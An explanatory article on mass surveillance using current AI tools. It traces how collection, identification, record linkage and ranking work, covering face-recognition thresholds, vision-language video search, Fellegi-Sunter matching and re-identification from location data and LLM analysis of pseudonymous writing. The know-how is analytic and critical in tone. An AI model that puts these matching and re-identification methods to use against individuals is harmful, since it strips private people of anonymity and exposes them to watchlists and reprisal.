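# Mass surveillance with existing AI tools, and whether it is a nearer threat than superintelligence

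## What is mass surveillance, and what used to limit it?

Mass surveillance is the monitoring of all or much of a population without individual suspicion. States do most of it, usually in the name of security or public order, and they now have AI tools that recognise faces, search video, read number plates and join records from many databases. Targeted surveillance is the monitoring of a particular person or group for a stated reason, as when a detective follows a suspected smuggler. Mass surveillance collects records before anyone is suspected, and those records may later give grounds for suspicion.

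People disagree about what counts as mass surveillance. The US Department of Defense says that the law and its own policies already bar it from mass surveillance of Americans. It also buys commercially available information, which is personal data that governments can buy from companies, such as phone location records. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) points out that the department does not count those purchases as mass domestic surveillance. Under the definition above, they do count whenever they cover large numbers of people who are not suspected of anything, regardless of who first collected the data.

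Watching people is also different from controlling them. A state that records where everybody goes gains knowledge, and it gains control when people lose their jobs or liberty, or become afraid to act, because of that knowledge. Either can exist without the other. An agency may collect records for years and do little with them, and a government can jail opponents it has barely watched.

People who debate the dangers of AI often discuss surveillance alongside superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some think mass surveillance with the tools governments already have is the nearer and more pressing threat. Others put superintelligence first, and some treat the two as parts of one problem.

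### Five steps and an ordinary Thursday

Any surveillance system, on paper or on a computer, works in five steps: collect, identify, link, rank, act.

Suppose a nurse drives to work at a hospital on an ordinary Thursday. She passes a plate reader, a camera that records number plates with the time and place in a searchable database. A weather app on her phone collects her location all day, and the app's maker sells the data. At lunch she pays by card at a pharmacy. Walking back to her car, she crosses a square where a few hundred people are protesting against deportations, and a city camera films her among them. At home, she writes an angry post under a made-up name about an immigration raid near the hospital.

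So far the five traces have only been collected, and nobody can learn much from them because a different organisation holds each one. The traces are linked to a number plate, a phone, a card, a face and an account, and several do not include her name.

Identification links each of these records to a person. The plate can be traced through the vehicle register and the card through a bank. An analyst can often work out who owns a phone from where it is at night. Face recognition software can run a one-to-many search, comparing her picture with every face in a database to find who she might be. The post used to be the hardest to link to a person. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text that can read, summarise and reason about text. It can sometimes recognise a writer by what she writes about and how. Just Security cites studies in which LLM agents matched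 pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles.

Linking the traces creates one record, and a few months of such days show her pattern of life: her routines, places and contacts. Linking also reveals facts that no single trace contains. For example, the same pharmacy purchase every month, together with a phone that is at a specialist clinic every sixth Tuesday, suggests an illness.

A city of a million people produces a million such records, too many for any office to read, so somebody has to rank them. Suppose an official asks for the people most likely to join the next protest against deportations. The nurse ranks near the top because she was in the square and wrote the post. She was there for forty seconds on the way to her car, but the record includes only the time and place, not her reason for being there.

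In the fifth step, someone acts on the results. An officer knocks at her door, border staff question her for longer, or her name goes on a watchlist that she has almost no means of challenging. The first four steps are watching, and control usually begins with the fifth. It can begin earlier if she hears that such lists exist and chooses to stop posting. This is a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech or conduct because they think someone is watching. If the face search returns the wrong name, every later step concerns the wrong woman, and the officer at the door sees only the finished list.

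### When every step took people

For most of the twentieth century, people did nearly all of this by hand. The US Army's domestic intelligence programme of the Vietnam era is a well-documented case, because a Senate subcommittee obtained many of the files. The programme grew out of preparations for riots in American cities and spread to civil rights groups, anti-war marchers, clergymen and politicians. It ran about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. The Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights' *Army Surveillance of Civilians* (1972) also gives the second figure, but presents it as a guess from fragmentary evidence, after allowing for duplicates and for files on the dead. The report also concludes that the Army appeared to have had more than 350 separate records centres.

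*Spies Among Us*, a history of the programme in The American Scholar, describes how much labour it took. In 1968 agents spent about 26,000 man-hours spying on a single camp of anti-poverty protesters in Washington, roughly what thirteen people work in a year. The Pentagon branch that analysed field reports had 15 agents for the whole United States. At the programme's height it received about 1,200 of these reports a month, plus a daily stack from the FBI a foot and a half high. By the end of 1969 the Army had put about 117,500 documents on computer and had millions more waiting.

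The Army collected information well but did everything after that poorly. To test how well the files fitted together, Senate staff took the names of 100 well-known Americans from one Army command's computer and found 22 of them in another's. The Army hardly ranked the groups in its files, which ranged from Unitarian congregations to the Weathermen, a violent radical group. Christopher Pyle, the former Army captain who exposed the programme in January 1970, testified that the Army judged its intelligence mainly by "volume, production, and speed". Staff of the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights wrote of the files' "utter uselessness".

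Although the files were useless to the Army, the people in them had reason to worry. The files held notes on finances, sex lives and psychiatric histories, and the Army gave police departments, the CIA, the Passport Office and government employers access to its data. Pyle's article and the Senate's investigation ended the programme. The shortage of readers had not stopped it, even though unread paper had piled up for years.

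East Germany shows how much surveillance a state can carry out when it is willing to pay for the labour. *The Lives of Others* (Jedlitschka, 2012), an account of the Stasi's archives, reports that the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, the ruling Communist Party's secret police, had 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informants in 1989, in a country of 16.4 million. That is one employee for every 180 citizens, compared with one for every 595 in the Soviet KGB. Including informants, the Stasi's ratio was about one in 59. At the ratio for employees, a country with the population of the United States would need nearly 1.9 million secret police employees.

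The Stasi's control of the post went through all five steps, and almost every step needed people. Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents, describes the routine. In East Germany's 15 letter-sorting offices, Stasi officers in postal uniforms checked the passing mail against large boards of wanted names and addresses. They recorded who wrote to whom in a card index and added details from the police register of residents. They pulled out letters with a suspicious address or envelope, and couriers took these to Stasi buildings. Staff there steamed the letters open, copied them, and resealed or kept them, normally within twelve hours, because the post office could not deliver them until the staff had finished. Machines for opening and closing letters came into wider use from the 1970s, but the postal section still had 2,192 officers in October 1989.

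Even this system was selective. In principle, someone looked at every envelope, but officers opened only the letters they had picked out. The Stasi's central card file covered six million people, about a million of them West Germans, and Jedlitschka reports that individual files ranged from a few pages to more than a hundred volumes.

The Stasi "did more than just snoop", according to the BStU, the agency that took charge of its files after 1990. It also acted on what it learned. It had people removed from their positions, ran covert campaigns to demoralise them, known as *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"), and investigated political crimes with powers close to a public prosecutor's. Jedlitschka gives even more weight to the myth that the Stasi saw everything, which kept most people obedient whether or not an officer was reading their letters.

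The Stasi Records Archive still holds 111 kilometres of documents. Jedlitschka argues that the filing system worked extremely well to the end and that the ageing party leaders failed to act on the information it gave them, and rejects the explanation that the Stasi was overwhelmed by its own paperwork. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) argues that the reports themselves gave the Party a distorted picture of society because the Stasi shared its ideological biases. Neither account attributes the collapse to a shortage of people to read the files. The main cost of watching East Germany was labour, which the state paid for over forty years and most other governments would not or could not have paid for.

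### Why collection outran analysis

The Army and the Stasi paid people to gather information and to read it. Gathering it now costs almost nothing. Phones, bank cards and apps produce records through normal use, and storage is so cheap that companies keep them. An agency no longer has to send anyone to follow people to learn where they went.

Paying people to read the records did not get cheaper at nearly the same rate. Several branches of the US military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day, according to Just Security. A person looking at one record every second, without sleeping, would need over 3,000 years to get through one day's additions.

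Ordinary software narrowed the gap for structured data. It could find the same phone number in two tables, or list every red car that used a certain road in a given month. Because the records are kept, an official can also search the past movements of people whom nobody suspected at the time. Conversations, letters and video were much harder to process. Somebody had to listen, read or watch, or at least sort the material into categories, before a computer could do much with it.

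In *AI and Mass Spying*, a December 2023 post on his blog Schneier on Security, the American security technologist Bruce Schneier used this difference to distinguish surveillance from spying. In his example, a private detective hired to put you under surveillance would report where you went, whom you talked to and what you bought, while one hired to spy on you with a bug or a phone tap would report what you said. The internet led to mass surveillance, but spying stayed small in scale because a person still had to make sense of the conversations. Schneier predicted that AI would remove that limit and bring mass spying, since a language model can summarize an hour-long meeting in a page, or sort millions of conversations by topic and report who is discussing what.

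Schneier's two categories overlap, because what people do often reveals what they think. The Stasi's postal section did both kinds of work, keeping a card index of correspondents and steaming open letters to read them. Most people call both "surveillance", but the distinction is useful because it identifies the part of the work that used to need a person.

Schneier concedes that the tools miss things and make mistakes, but replies that humans do too, and that software can run in millions of copies. This answers the worry about volume better than the worry about error, because copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake about the same sort of person, while a thousand human listeners would make different ones. The forecast capability has largely arrived. LLMs can now take in reports, transcripts and posts in their original form, as Just Security describes, and infer a writer's politics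 from text that never states them. An analyst can therefore start with an opinion and search for people who hold it, whereas older tools mostly started with a name or a number. This capability alone doesn't show whether any agency has used it on the conversations of a whole population.

The nurse stands to lose practical obscurity, the protection people have when information about them exists but takes too much work or money to find and assemble. Decades ago, a good detective could have pieced together much of her Thursday by talking to shopkeepers and colleagues and following her car for a day, but nobody would have paid for that without a reason. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns in a statement quoted by Just Security that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale. Amodei was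 in a dispute with the Pentagon over this use of AI when he made the point, but the nurse's five traces support it independently.

Practical obscurity is the privacy people had because it was expensive to pay someone to read their files. It was never a right, and no legislature designed it. It protected criminals as well as law-abiding people, and police can fairly argue that some of it should go. Software now does a growing share of the reading for far less money.

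## How does software find a person or an event in video?

A video file is a series of still pictures, often 25 a second, and a computer stores each picture as a grid of coloured dots. The file from the city camera in the square has no labels that name the nurse, identify her as a person or identify the crowd as a protest. Without them, an official can look up the footage only by camera and time. Video software adds these labels, mostly in a fixed order.

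### From dots to tracks

The software first detects the people and vehicles in each frame. It uses a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train the network on pictures in which people have drawn boxes round every person and vehicle, and training changes the parameters until the network's boxes are close to the human ones. For each new frame, the trained network returns a list of boxes with labels and confidence scores, such as "person, 0.91". It tends to miss people who are small in the picture, badly lit or half hidden.

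The nurse's forty seconds in the square produce about a thousand boxes, which a tracking program joins into a track, one person's path through one camera's view with a start and end time. The program predicts where each box should be in the next frame, then pairs the predictions with new boxes that overlap them or look similar. Tracks often break. If a bus passes in front of her, the program may start a new track when she reappears and count her twice.

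Following a person from one camera to another, which engineers call re-identification, is harder. Another network turns each cropped picture into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar pictures get similar lists. Two pictures of a tall man in a yellow coat should get similar lists even if one shows his back. The method relies mostly on clothing, build and bags, so it works without a visible face, but it works badly once people change clothes or when a dozen hospital staff leave in the same uniform. A match means only that two people look alike from a distance, but an operator can still use it to follow the man in the yellow coat along a street until a camera gets a clear view of his face.

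Vehicles are easier to identify because they carry a printed identifier. A plate reader finds the plate in the picture, straightens the image and recognises the characters. The result is ordinary text, so police could build searchable plate networks long before they could search other footage. The plate reader may misread an 8 as a B, and one wrong character can point to somebody else's car.

Newer systems still use many of these components. The system in *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a large AI model to judge whether a video shows a crime, but runs a separate detector and tracker to follow the objects in the scene.

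### Faces, scores and thresholds

Face recognition also starts with detection, but of faces. The software then aligns each face by locating points such as the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth, and rotating and scaling the picture to put them in standard positions. A network turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of often 512 numbers. Engineers train this network on photographs of a very large number of people, with many of each person, adjusting it until pictures of the same person get similar embeddings and pictures of different people do not.

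To compare two faces, the software computes a similarity score from their embeddings $a$ and $b$, commonly the cosine similarity:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the lists, so only their direction counts. A score of 1 means the lists point the same way.

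Suppose embeddings had only three numbers. The nurse's face in the square gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and her licence photo gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both vectors have length 1, so the score is their dot product, 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. A stranger's licence photo, (0, 0.6, 0.8), scores 0.36 against the face in the square.

The software produces these scores, and somebody has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as a match. At 0.9, the nurse matches her own photo and the stranger does not. But a blurred picture of the nurse might score 0.7, which would be a miss. Her sister might score 0.92, which would be a false match, meaning that records or images of two different people are wrongly treated as belonging to the same person. Raising the threshold gives fewer false matches and more misses, and the balance depends on picture quality and differs between demographic groups. Different products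 score on different scales, so a "0.9" means little without the name of the software.

Agencies use the same scores both to check a claimed identity and to identify an unknown person. A passport gate makes a one-to-one check, comparing the traveller's face with the photo in her passport. In a one-to-many search, an officer has a face without a name, and the software usually returns a ranked list of candidates from a database. If the agency sets no threshold, the software returns a full list even when the right person is not in the database. In one large search, Interpol matched 126 suspected terrorist fighters from 108,076 faces in propaganda (Amir, 2026, *Interpol uses AI to identify 126 terrorists by analyzing over 100,000 images*).

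Live face recognition compares the face of each person who passes a camera with the faces on a watchlist. If 10,000 people pass and the watchlist has 1,000 names, the software makes ten million comparisons, each of which could produce a false match. The International Bar Association's *The evolution of surveillance technology* reports that five million faces were scanned this way in the UK in one year, double the number from the year before.

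These uses are hard to classify as either targeted or mass surveillance. A one-to-many search can concern a single suspect, but it needs a database that may hold millions of people whom nobody suspects. Live face recognition is used to find a short list of people, but the software has to compute an embedding for everyone else who passes the camera too.

### From menus to sentences

Software can use boxes, tracks and faces to work out who is in a video and where they are. To recognize what people were doing, it used to need a vendor to prepare it for each activity. A vendor that wanted to offer "abandoned bag" or "person climbing fence" had to collect examples, train a detector and add an item to a menu. Stanley (2025), in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, quotes someone in the industry who says vendors sold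 these older products "way beyond real-life performance". Users could combine menu items, and as early as 2019 they could search for a man in a purple shirt with a violin case, but they couldn't easily search for anything that wasn't on the menu.

Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video with text and answer questions about them, removed most of that restriction. Developers train them on enormous numbers of pictures with text, so that the models represent a sentence and a picture of what it describes in similar ways. In Stanley's example, an older network needs many photographs of zebras before it can find one, while a VLM may need none because its training text described a zebra as resembling a horse with stripes. The user can type a description of what to find without an engineer first preparing the software for that search.

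Intelligence services have noticed these tools. The Financial Times' *New AI espionage powers trigger Putin camera scare*, also published in The Irish Times as *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), draws on interviews with nearly a dozen people, including intelligence officers and security officials in four countries. It reports that older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, while the new ones accept an almost unlimited range of questions. An officer can search for two men handing a bag to each other, a person who has changed clothes several times in a day, or a car that has passed the same spot repeatedly. "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects," said an unnamed European official whose country uses the technology in its cities. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, identifies the same change as the interesting part of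 the story.

Some of these searches need the new models much more than others. A plate reader and a simple count will find a car that keeps coming back. Searching for the bag requires a model that can recognise an action from a few seconds of video. Finding the person who changes clothes takes almost every method at once, because re-identification by clothing fails and the system has to fall back on a face or a way of walking. Language search therefore adds some new abilities and makes old ones much easier to use.

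The article's main case is Tehran, where Israeli intelligence collected footage from traffic cameras and looked for patterns in the movements of senior officials' bodyguards. This helped to locate the meeting on 28 February 2026 at which Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, was killed. Human sources and other intelligence also contributed, and outsiders can't tell how much the video added. Iran's own hacking may be better evidence that analysis is what matters. It had broken into security cameras in Israel but got limited use out of them because it had no way to process the footage.

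The strongest claims about performance come from people who sell the tools. In The Irish Times, Matan Goldner, whose company Conntour counts Israeli intelligence among its clients, spoke of finding the exact moment among thousands of hours of video and thousands of feeds. A co-founder of another vendor, Airis, said AI had cut this sort of work from days to minutes. The same article reports that Israel and its allies failed to find Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas chief in Gaza, despite spending vast resources and even trying to pick out his long stride in crowds. Soldiers killed him in October 2024 in what the military called a chance encounter. A drone had filmed him just before but did not recognise him behind goggles and a scarf.

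### ForeSea, step by step

Published research gives more detail about how such a search works and how often it succeeds. *ForeSea* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, describes a search system for surveillance video built from components that anyone can obtain. An investigator could, for example, give the system a photo of a man and ask when he joined a fight.

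Long before the investigator asks a question, a tracking program cuts the recordings into short clips, each following one person, and drops the stretches with nobody in them. An encoder turns each clip into an embedding and stores it with the camera number, the time and the person's position in the picture. When the investigator asks, the same encoder turns the photo and the question into one embedding, and the database returns the three clips whose embeddings are closest to it. VideoLLaMA3, a video model with 7 billion parameters, then uses those clips and the question to write an answer with start and end times.

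The system takes an average of 2.6 seconds to answer, spending half a second finding the clips and the rest writing the response. It is quick because it has already done the slow work of indexing every person who walked past the camera, which it has to do to make any one of them findable.

Park and colleagues tested ForeSea on 1,041 multiple-choice questions about real surveillance recordings, which average just under six minutes. Language models drafted the questions, and human reviewers threw out half of the drafts. ForeSea answered 66.0% of the questions correctly. It did far worse at identifying when the event happened, and the time spans it gave overlapped with the correct ones by an average of 13.6%.

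Temporal overlap is the time that the system's interval and the correct interval share, divided by the total time they cover together. If a fight lasts thirty seconds and the system returns a thirty-second window that catches only about seven seconds of it, the overlap is 13.6%. The score is the same if the system returns 220 seconds of video that include the whole fight. An average of 13.6% can also come from a few good answers and many complete misses.

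Park and colleagues conclude from low scores like this that video models often infer the right answer from the general look of a recording without finding the evidence for it. An investigator can watch all of a six-minute recording, but with a month of footage, a correct answer that points to the wrong minute is close to useless because nobody can check it.

Some of the weakness doesn't come from the model's vision. When Park and colleagues replaced the video with accurate, timestamped descriptions written by people, accuracy rose to 83.2%, but overlap reached only 31.1%. The clip search made little difference overall, since VideoLLaMA3 on its own scored 64.6% for accuracy and 13.2% for overlap. But it raised accuracy from 49.5% to 60.5% on questions about finding a particular person from a photo, the task an investigator would care about most.

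### When nobody has asked about a particular person

ForeSea answers questions about past footage when someone asks. Other researchers have tested whether a model can find trouble in video on its own and so replace the guard who watches the screens.

Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, asked four freely available models of up to 8 billion parameters to describe videos, then used a text classifier to label each description. On videos that showed a fight or normal activity, the models were right 82% to 86% of the time, with false-positive rates of 8.5% to 24.5%. Blurring the faces reduced their accuracy by only two to five percentage points, so software can look for behaviour without identifying anyone. The team judged the models promising for simple tasks such as spotting fights, but too unreliable for complex surveillance without human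 supervision.

*VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that takes one frame per second of video and asks a model a yes-or-no question about it, such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" The system sends frames that get a confident yes to a human officer. The most selective of the four models tested, all with about 7 billion parameters, was Qwen2.5-VL. It flagged at least one frame in 66.9% of 950 crime videos, and the rate ranged from 87% for fights to 23% for shootings. Each question named the crime that the video was known to contain, which made the task easier.

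People then checked 5,909 frames by eye. Qwen2.5-VL caught only about 25% of the frames in which they could recognise the crime, and it wrongly flagged about 6% of the rest. Another model, InstructBLIP, caught 95% but also flagged 82% of the frames with no visible crime, which makes it nearly useless as a filter. On entirely ordinary videos, Qwen2.5-VL flagged about 0.07% of frames, or roughly sixty a day per question for a camera that records continuously. VESSI's advertised saving of more than 85% in review time compares the model's running time with the length of the videos and leaves out the time an officer spends reviewing the flagged frames.

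Some of these misses come from using single frames. A still of a man carrying a television out of a house could equally show a burglary or a house move, and a gunshot may fall between two sampled frames. ForeSea's model gets whole clips, so it can use what happened before and after.

The wording of the request matters about as much. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a light version of Google's model, on surveillance clips of one to three seconds. When their own prompt asked only for abnormal behaviour, the model raised almost no false alarms but caught about 5% of the abnormal clips at best. When the prompt listed the kinds of abnormality, the best version caught 53%, and about four in five of its alarms were right. Stanley worries about users who will just type "if someone is behaving suspiciously". On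 this evidence, the model would miss most of what those users had in mind, and the request would leave the definition of suspicious to the model.

Speed is less of an obstacle. MoniTor, a system for live video (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), uses one model to describe each frame and another to rate how abnormal the scene is, given what came just before. It produces a new rating every 0.6 seconds, about five seconds behind events, on two consumer graphics cards.

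### How much is the fault of small models?

ForeSea, VESSI and the 2025 evaluation all used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. An agency can run models this small on its own machines, without sending footage to an outside company. But they are far behind the best models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a well-funded agency could do.

Size alone makes a modest difference. Park and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL in two sizes. The 72-billion-parameter version reached 60.7% accuracy and 12.7% overlap, compared with 58.9% and 7.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Newer generations make a bigger difference. On *RVG-Bench* (2026), a general test of locating moments in video with sound, Gemini-3-Pro averaged 44.4% overlap and the small Video-R1-7B only 6.4%. The gap is narrower for labelling and describing incidents on CCTV. On one measure in *Thinking with Cameras*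 (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna scored 57.6 and Video-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 53.2.

The most useful comparison is *AnyGroundBench* (Otsubo, Fujii and colleagues, 2026), which includes street-camera and dashboard-camera clips under the heading of public security. The models tested had to find when an event happened, where in the picture it happened, or both. An answer passes if it overlaps the correct one by at least 30%, so the pass rates are not comparable with ForeSea's average.

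| Model | Right time | Right place, given the time | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.0% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after extra training | 83.6% | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 75.2% | 56.0% | 28.4% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 76.0% | 93.6% | 18.8% |

GPT-4o could almost never find the right place, while GPT-6-Astra nearly always can. After training on a few hundred examples of this kind, the small Qwen model beat GPT-6-Astra at finding the right time. It had been weak at this largely because it lacked such training, which an agency could provide using its own footage.

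Finding both the right time and the right place remains hard, and no model scored above 28.4%. Scores are low partly because the measure multiplies the results for time and place. An answer with half the right time and, during that time, half the right area scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and fails. Even so, GPT-6-Astra's fall from 76.0% and 93.6% to 18.8% is steep, and Otsubo and colleagues take it as a sign that the strongest models still struggle to connect when something happens with where it happens.

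The public-security clips average 16 seconds, so they are a fair test of the last stage of a system like ForeSea, in which the video model receives a few short clips and describes what happened in them. A separate search step chooses those clips from the thousands of hours that Goldner describes, and if it misses the relevant clip, a better video model won't help.

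## How does data matching turn scattered records into a profile?

Suppose an official has used a video search to find a clip of the nurse crossing the square, with a time, a place and perhaps her name. Other organisations hold records of what medicines she takes, where she sleeps and who her friends are. To use those records, the official needs data matching, which means deciding which records in different databases concern the same person and joining them.

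The simplest method is exact matching. Software takes a value from one table, such as a phone number, and looks for the same value in another. If the nurse gave her pharmacy the same number she gave her bank, one query joins her prescriptions to her salary. Joins can also be chained. The vehicle register links the nurse's license plate to her address, and the address links her to everyone else who lives there.

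Exact matching fails when the shared value is missing, mistyped or used by two people. Couples share phones, and phone companies give old numbers to new customers. Requiring the name, birth date and address to agree exactly would count "Anne-Marie" on one form and "Anne Marie" on another as two women. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes Splink, the software the ministry built to join its court, prison and probation records. The ministry rejected exact rules partly because they tend to miss many true matches.

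### Multiplying the odds

Splink uses a method from Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), which compares two records field by field and attaches two probabilities to each result. The first, m, is the chance of that result if both records belong to the same person. For agreement, m is below 1 because people move house, change their names and make typing errors. The second, u, is the chance of the same result if the records belong to two different people. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a Ministry of Justice guide for Splink users, describes m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence.

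Each field that agrees multiplies the odds of a match by m/u:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{m_1}{u_1} \times \frac{m_2}{u_2} \times \cdots$$

In an example with invented numbers, an official compares the nurse's pharmacy record with one record from a file of 100 million people, in which she appears once. Before the comparison, the odds that the record from the file is hers are about one to 100 million.

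| Field that agrees | m | u | m/u | Odds so far | Match probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | 1 to 105,000 | 0.001% |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 0.00003 | 32,333 | 0.31 to 1 | 23.5% |
| Postcode | 0.8 | 0.0001 | 8,000 | 2,457 to 1 | 99.96% |

A record with the nurse's surname and birth date is still unlikely to be hers, because several strangers share both. Among 100 million strangers, one in a thousand has her surname, and three in 100,000 of those have her birth date, which leaves three people. Her own record agrees on both fields with probability 0.92, so it accounts for 0.92 of the 3.92 records that the official should expect to find, or 23.5%. The postcode then eliminates almost all of the strangers.

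Fields that disagree lower the probability of a match. If the nurse has moved and the postcodes differ, the multiplier is (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.0001), or about 0.2, and the probability drops from 23.5% to about 6%.

Fellegi and Sunter sort pairs of records into three groups: links, non-links and "possible links" that a clerk has to check. An agency chooses how many false links and false non-links it will tolerate, and this fixes an upper and a lower threshold for m/u. They proved that no other rule with the same error rates sends fewer pairs to the clerk. They wanted to minimize manual checking because it was the expensive part, even in 1969.

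The multiplication is only valid if coincidences in different fields are independent, and in families they aren't. If the nurse had a twin sister in the same postcode, both women's records would score 99.96%. Using average values of u can also give the wrong probability. If one person in a hundred has the surname, the official should expect 30 strangers to match on the first two fields, and the probability is 3% instead of 23.5%. Fellegi and Sunter therefore give rarer names more weight. A matching birth date can also be weak evidence, because some offices enter 1 January when they don't know the real date.

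The Ministry of Justice uses this method on a large scale. Its six source systems held 65.7 million records before duplicates were removed, about 39 million of them from the family and civil courts. Analysts used to wait up to a year for linked data and now get a new version every week, without names, for statistical work. The ministry also matches records to track named people. In a pilot in Essex, Splink finds the police numbers of people on probation, and the ministry sends those numbers to the police each day to learn of any arrests.

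Nobody knows exactly how often Splink is wrong. The ministry has staff label samples of record pairs by hand, but the labels vary with the person doing the labelling, and people can't always tell whether two records belong to the same person. The ministry also acknowledges that matching may be less accurate for groups whose records have more typing errors or gaps. Mistakes can spread because the software gathers linked records into clusters, each of which should represent one person. If record A matches B and B matches C, all three usually end up in the same cluster, so one false match can merge the histories of two people. Once someone notices an error, ministry staff can record a correction so that it does not recur.

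### From a joined record to a pattern of life

Once the records are joined, software can sort them by time and look for repetition. The places where the nurse's phone spends most nights and most working hours are probably her home and her workplace. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) lists what earlier researchers had predicted from location data, including income, age, sleeping hours, friendships and personality.

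This works because people are repetitive. *Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution* describes an analysis of 50,000 people's phone records that found their movements to be at most 93% predictable, even for an ideal forecaster. Real software may do worse. An official who knows someone's routine can also look for departures from it. If the nurse leaves her phone at home on the day of the next protest, the official can still see that it wasn't at the hospital as usual.

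The same data also reveals her contacts. Software draws a network in which each person is a point and a line joins any two people who call each other, share an address or are repeatedly in the same place. People who call each other also tend to meet. *Interplay between Telecommunications and Face-to-Face Interactions* (Calabrese, Smoreda and colleagues, 2011) examined a year of records from over a million European phone customers. Close to 70% of the pairs who called each other at least once a month had also been near the same phone mast at the same time.

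The reverse inference, from shared places to friendship, requires the same care about coincidence as matching surnames. Two phones in an otherwise empty car park at 2 a.m. on three different nights are much stronger evidence than two phones in a hospital at noon, when hundreds of others are there. Even so, *Group Colocation Behavior in Technological Social Networks* reports that a small number of shared locations strongly predicted whether two users of the photo site Flickr were friends. A line between two people in the network still doesn't show what they were doing together. The nurse may be linked to a protest organiser because they take the same bus.

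A person's network of contacts can also identify them. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, researchers used the calls and texts of 43,606 phone subscribers to try to match people's contact patterns in a later week to the first 15 weeks of data. They succeeded 52.4% of the time. Someone who buys a new phone but keeps calling the same people may therefore be easy to find again.

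Commercial platforms, including those Palantir sells to US immigration authorities, combine such histories and networks for investigators. The underlying location records often carry a device number instead of a name, and their sellers may call them anonymous.

### How few facts pick out one person

Latanya Sweeney, then at Carnegie Mellon University, paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the names, addresses, postcodes, birth dates and sexes of 54,805 voters. Many US states were distributing hospital records that omitted names but included postcodes, birth dates and sexes. Anyone with both could match them on those three details and attach a diagnosis to a name. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that the combination of these details was probably unique for 87% of Americans.

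Sweeney's famous figure is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not fully explain the gap because Sweeney's paper gave too little detail about the method, but a rough calculation supports the lower figure. The typical American under 50 was one of about 200 people with the same postcode, sex and year of birth. If birthdays are spread evenly, the chance that none of the other 199 has the same birthday is (364/365)<sup>199</sup>, or 58%. Nearly all of this uniqueness comes from the exact day of birth, since Golle found that only 0.2% of people were unique by postcode, sex and year of birth.

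Location data identifies people even more easily. A 2013 study of 1.5 million phone users, which Farzanehfar and colleagues summarise, found that four points, each a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of them. The nurse left about that many on Thursday, at the plate reader, the hospital, the pharmacy where she paid by card and the camera in the square. Three of those records can lead to her name. If only one phone in the weather app's data was in all four places at the right times, it is hers, and the official learns everywhere else it has been.

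Critics replied that such results came from small datasets, and that in a whole country many people would share any four points. One of them, Khaled El Emam, estimated that only about 1% of people would be unique in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested his method on three months of records from a million people. From a sample of 200,000, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the million, but the true figure was about 70%. The method underestimates uniqueness because it assumes that everyone who is not unique matches exactly one other person.

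Their own model estimates that four points would single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million. That figure is extrapolated from one million people, and the lower limit they could prove is only 22%, rising to 87% with a fifth point. Results also vary by place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of phone users in Shenzhen, China, and that further points raised this only to about 80%.

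The tests used four points chosen at random from a person's whole record. Four points from one working day may single out fewer people, since a colleague could easily have driven the same road to the same hospital and used the same pharmacy. Putting a name to a unique record also requires finding the same facts in a file that includes names, as Sweeney did with the voter list.

### What language models add

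All these methods need data in rows and columns. LLMs can work from plain text, such as the nurse's angry post.

LLMs can do the older kind of matching too. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov wrote an algorithm that recognised Netflix customers in supposedly anonymous data from a few film ratings. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave LLM agents the same task with plain instructions. Each agent had to find a customer among 1,000 from two of that customer's ratings, with errors deliberately added to the stars and dates. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the older algorithm, or 60.2% with a looser setting for dates. Claude 4.5 managed 53.3%, so the gain in accuracy depended on the model. With eight ratings, every method was above 97%. The larger change is that the agents could do this without anyone designing a matching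 algorithm for them.

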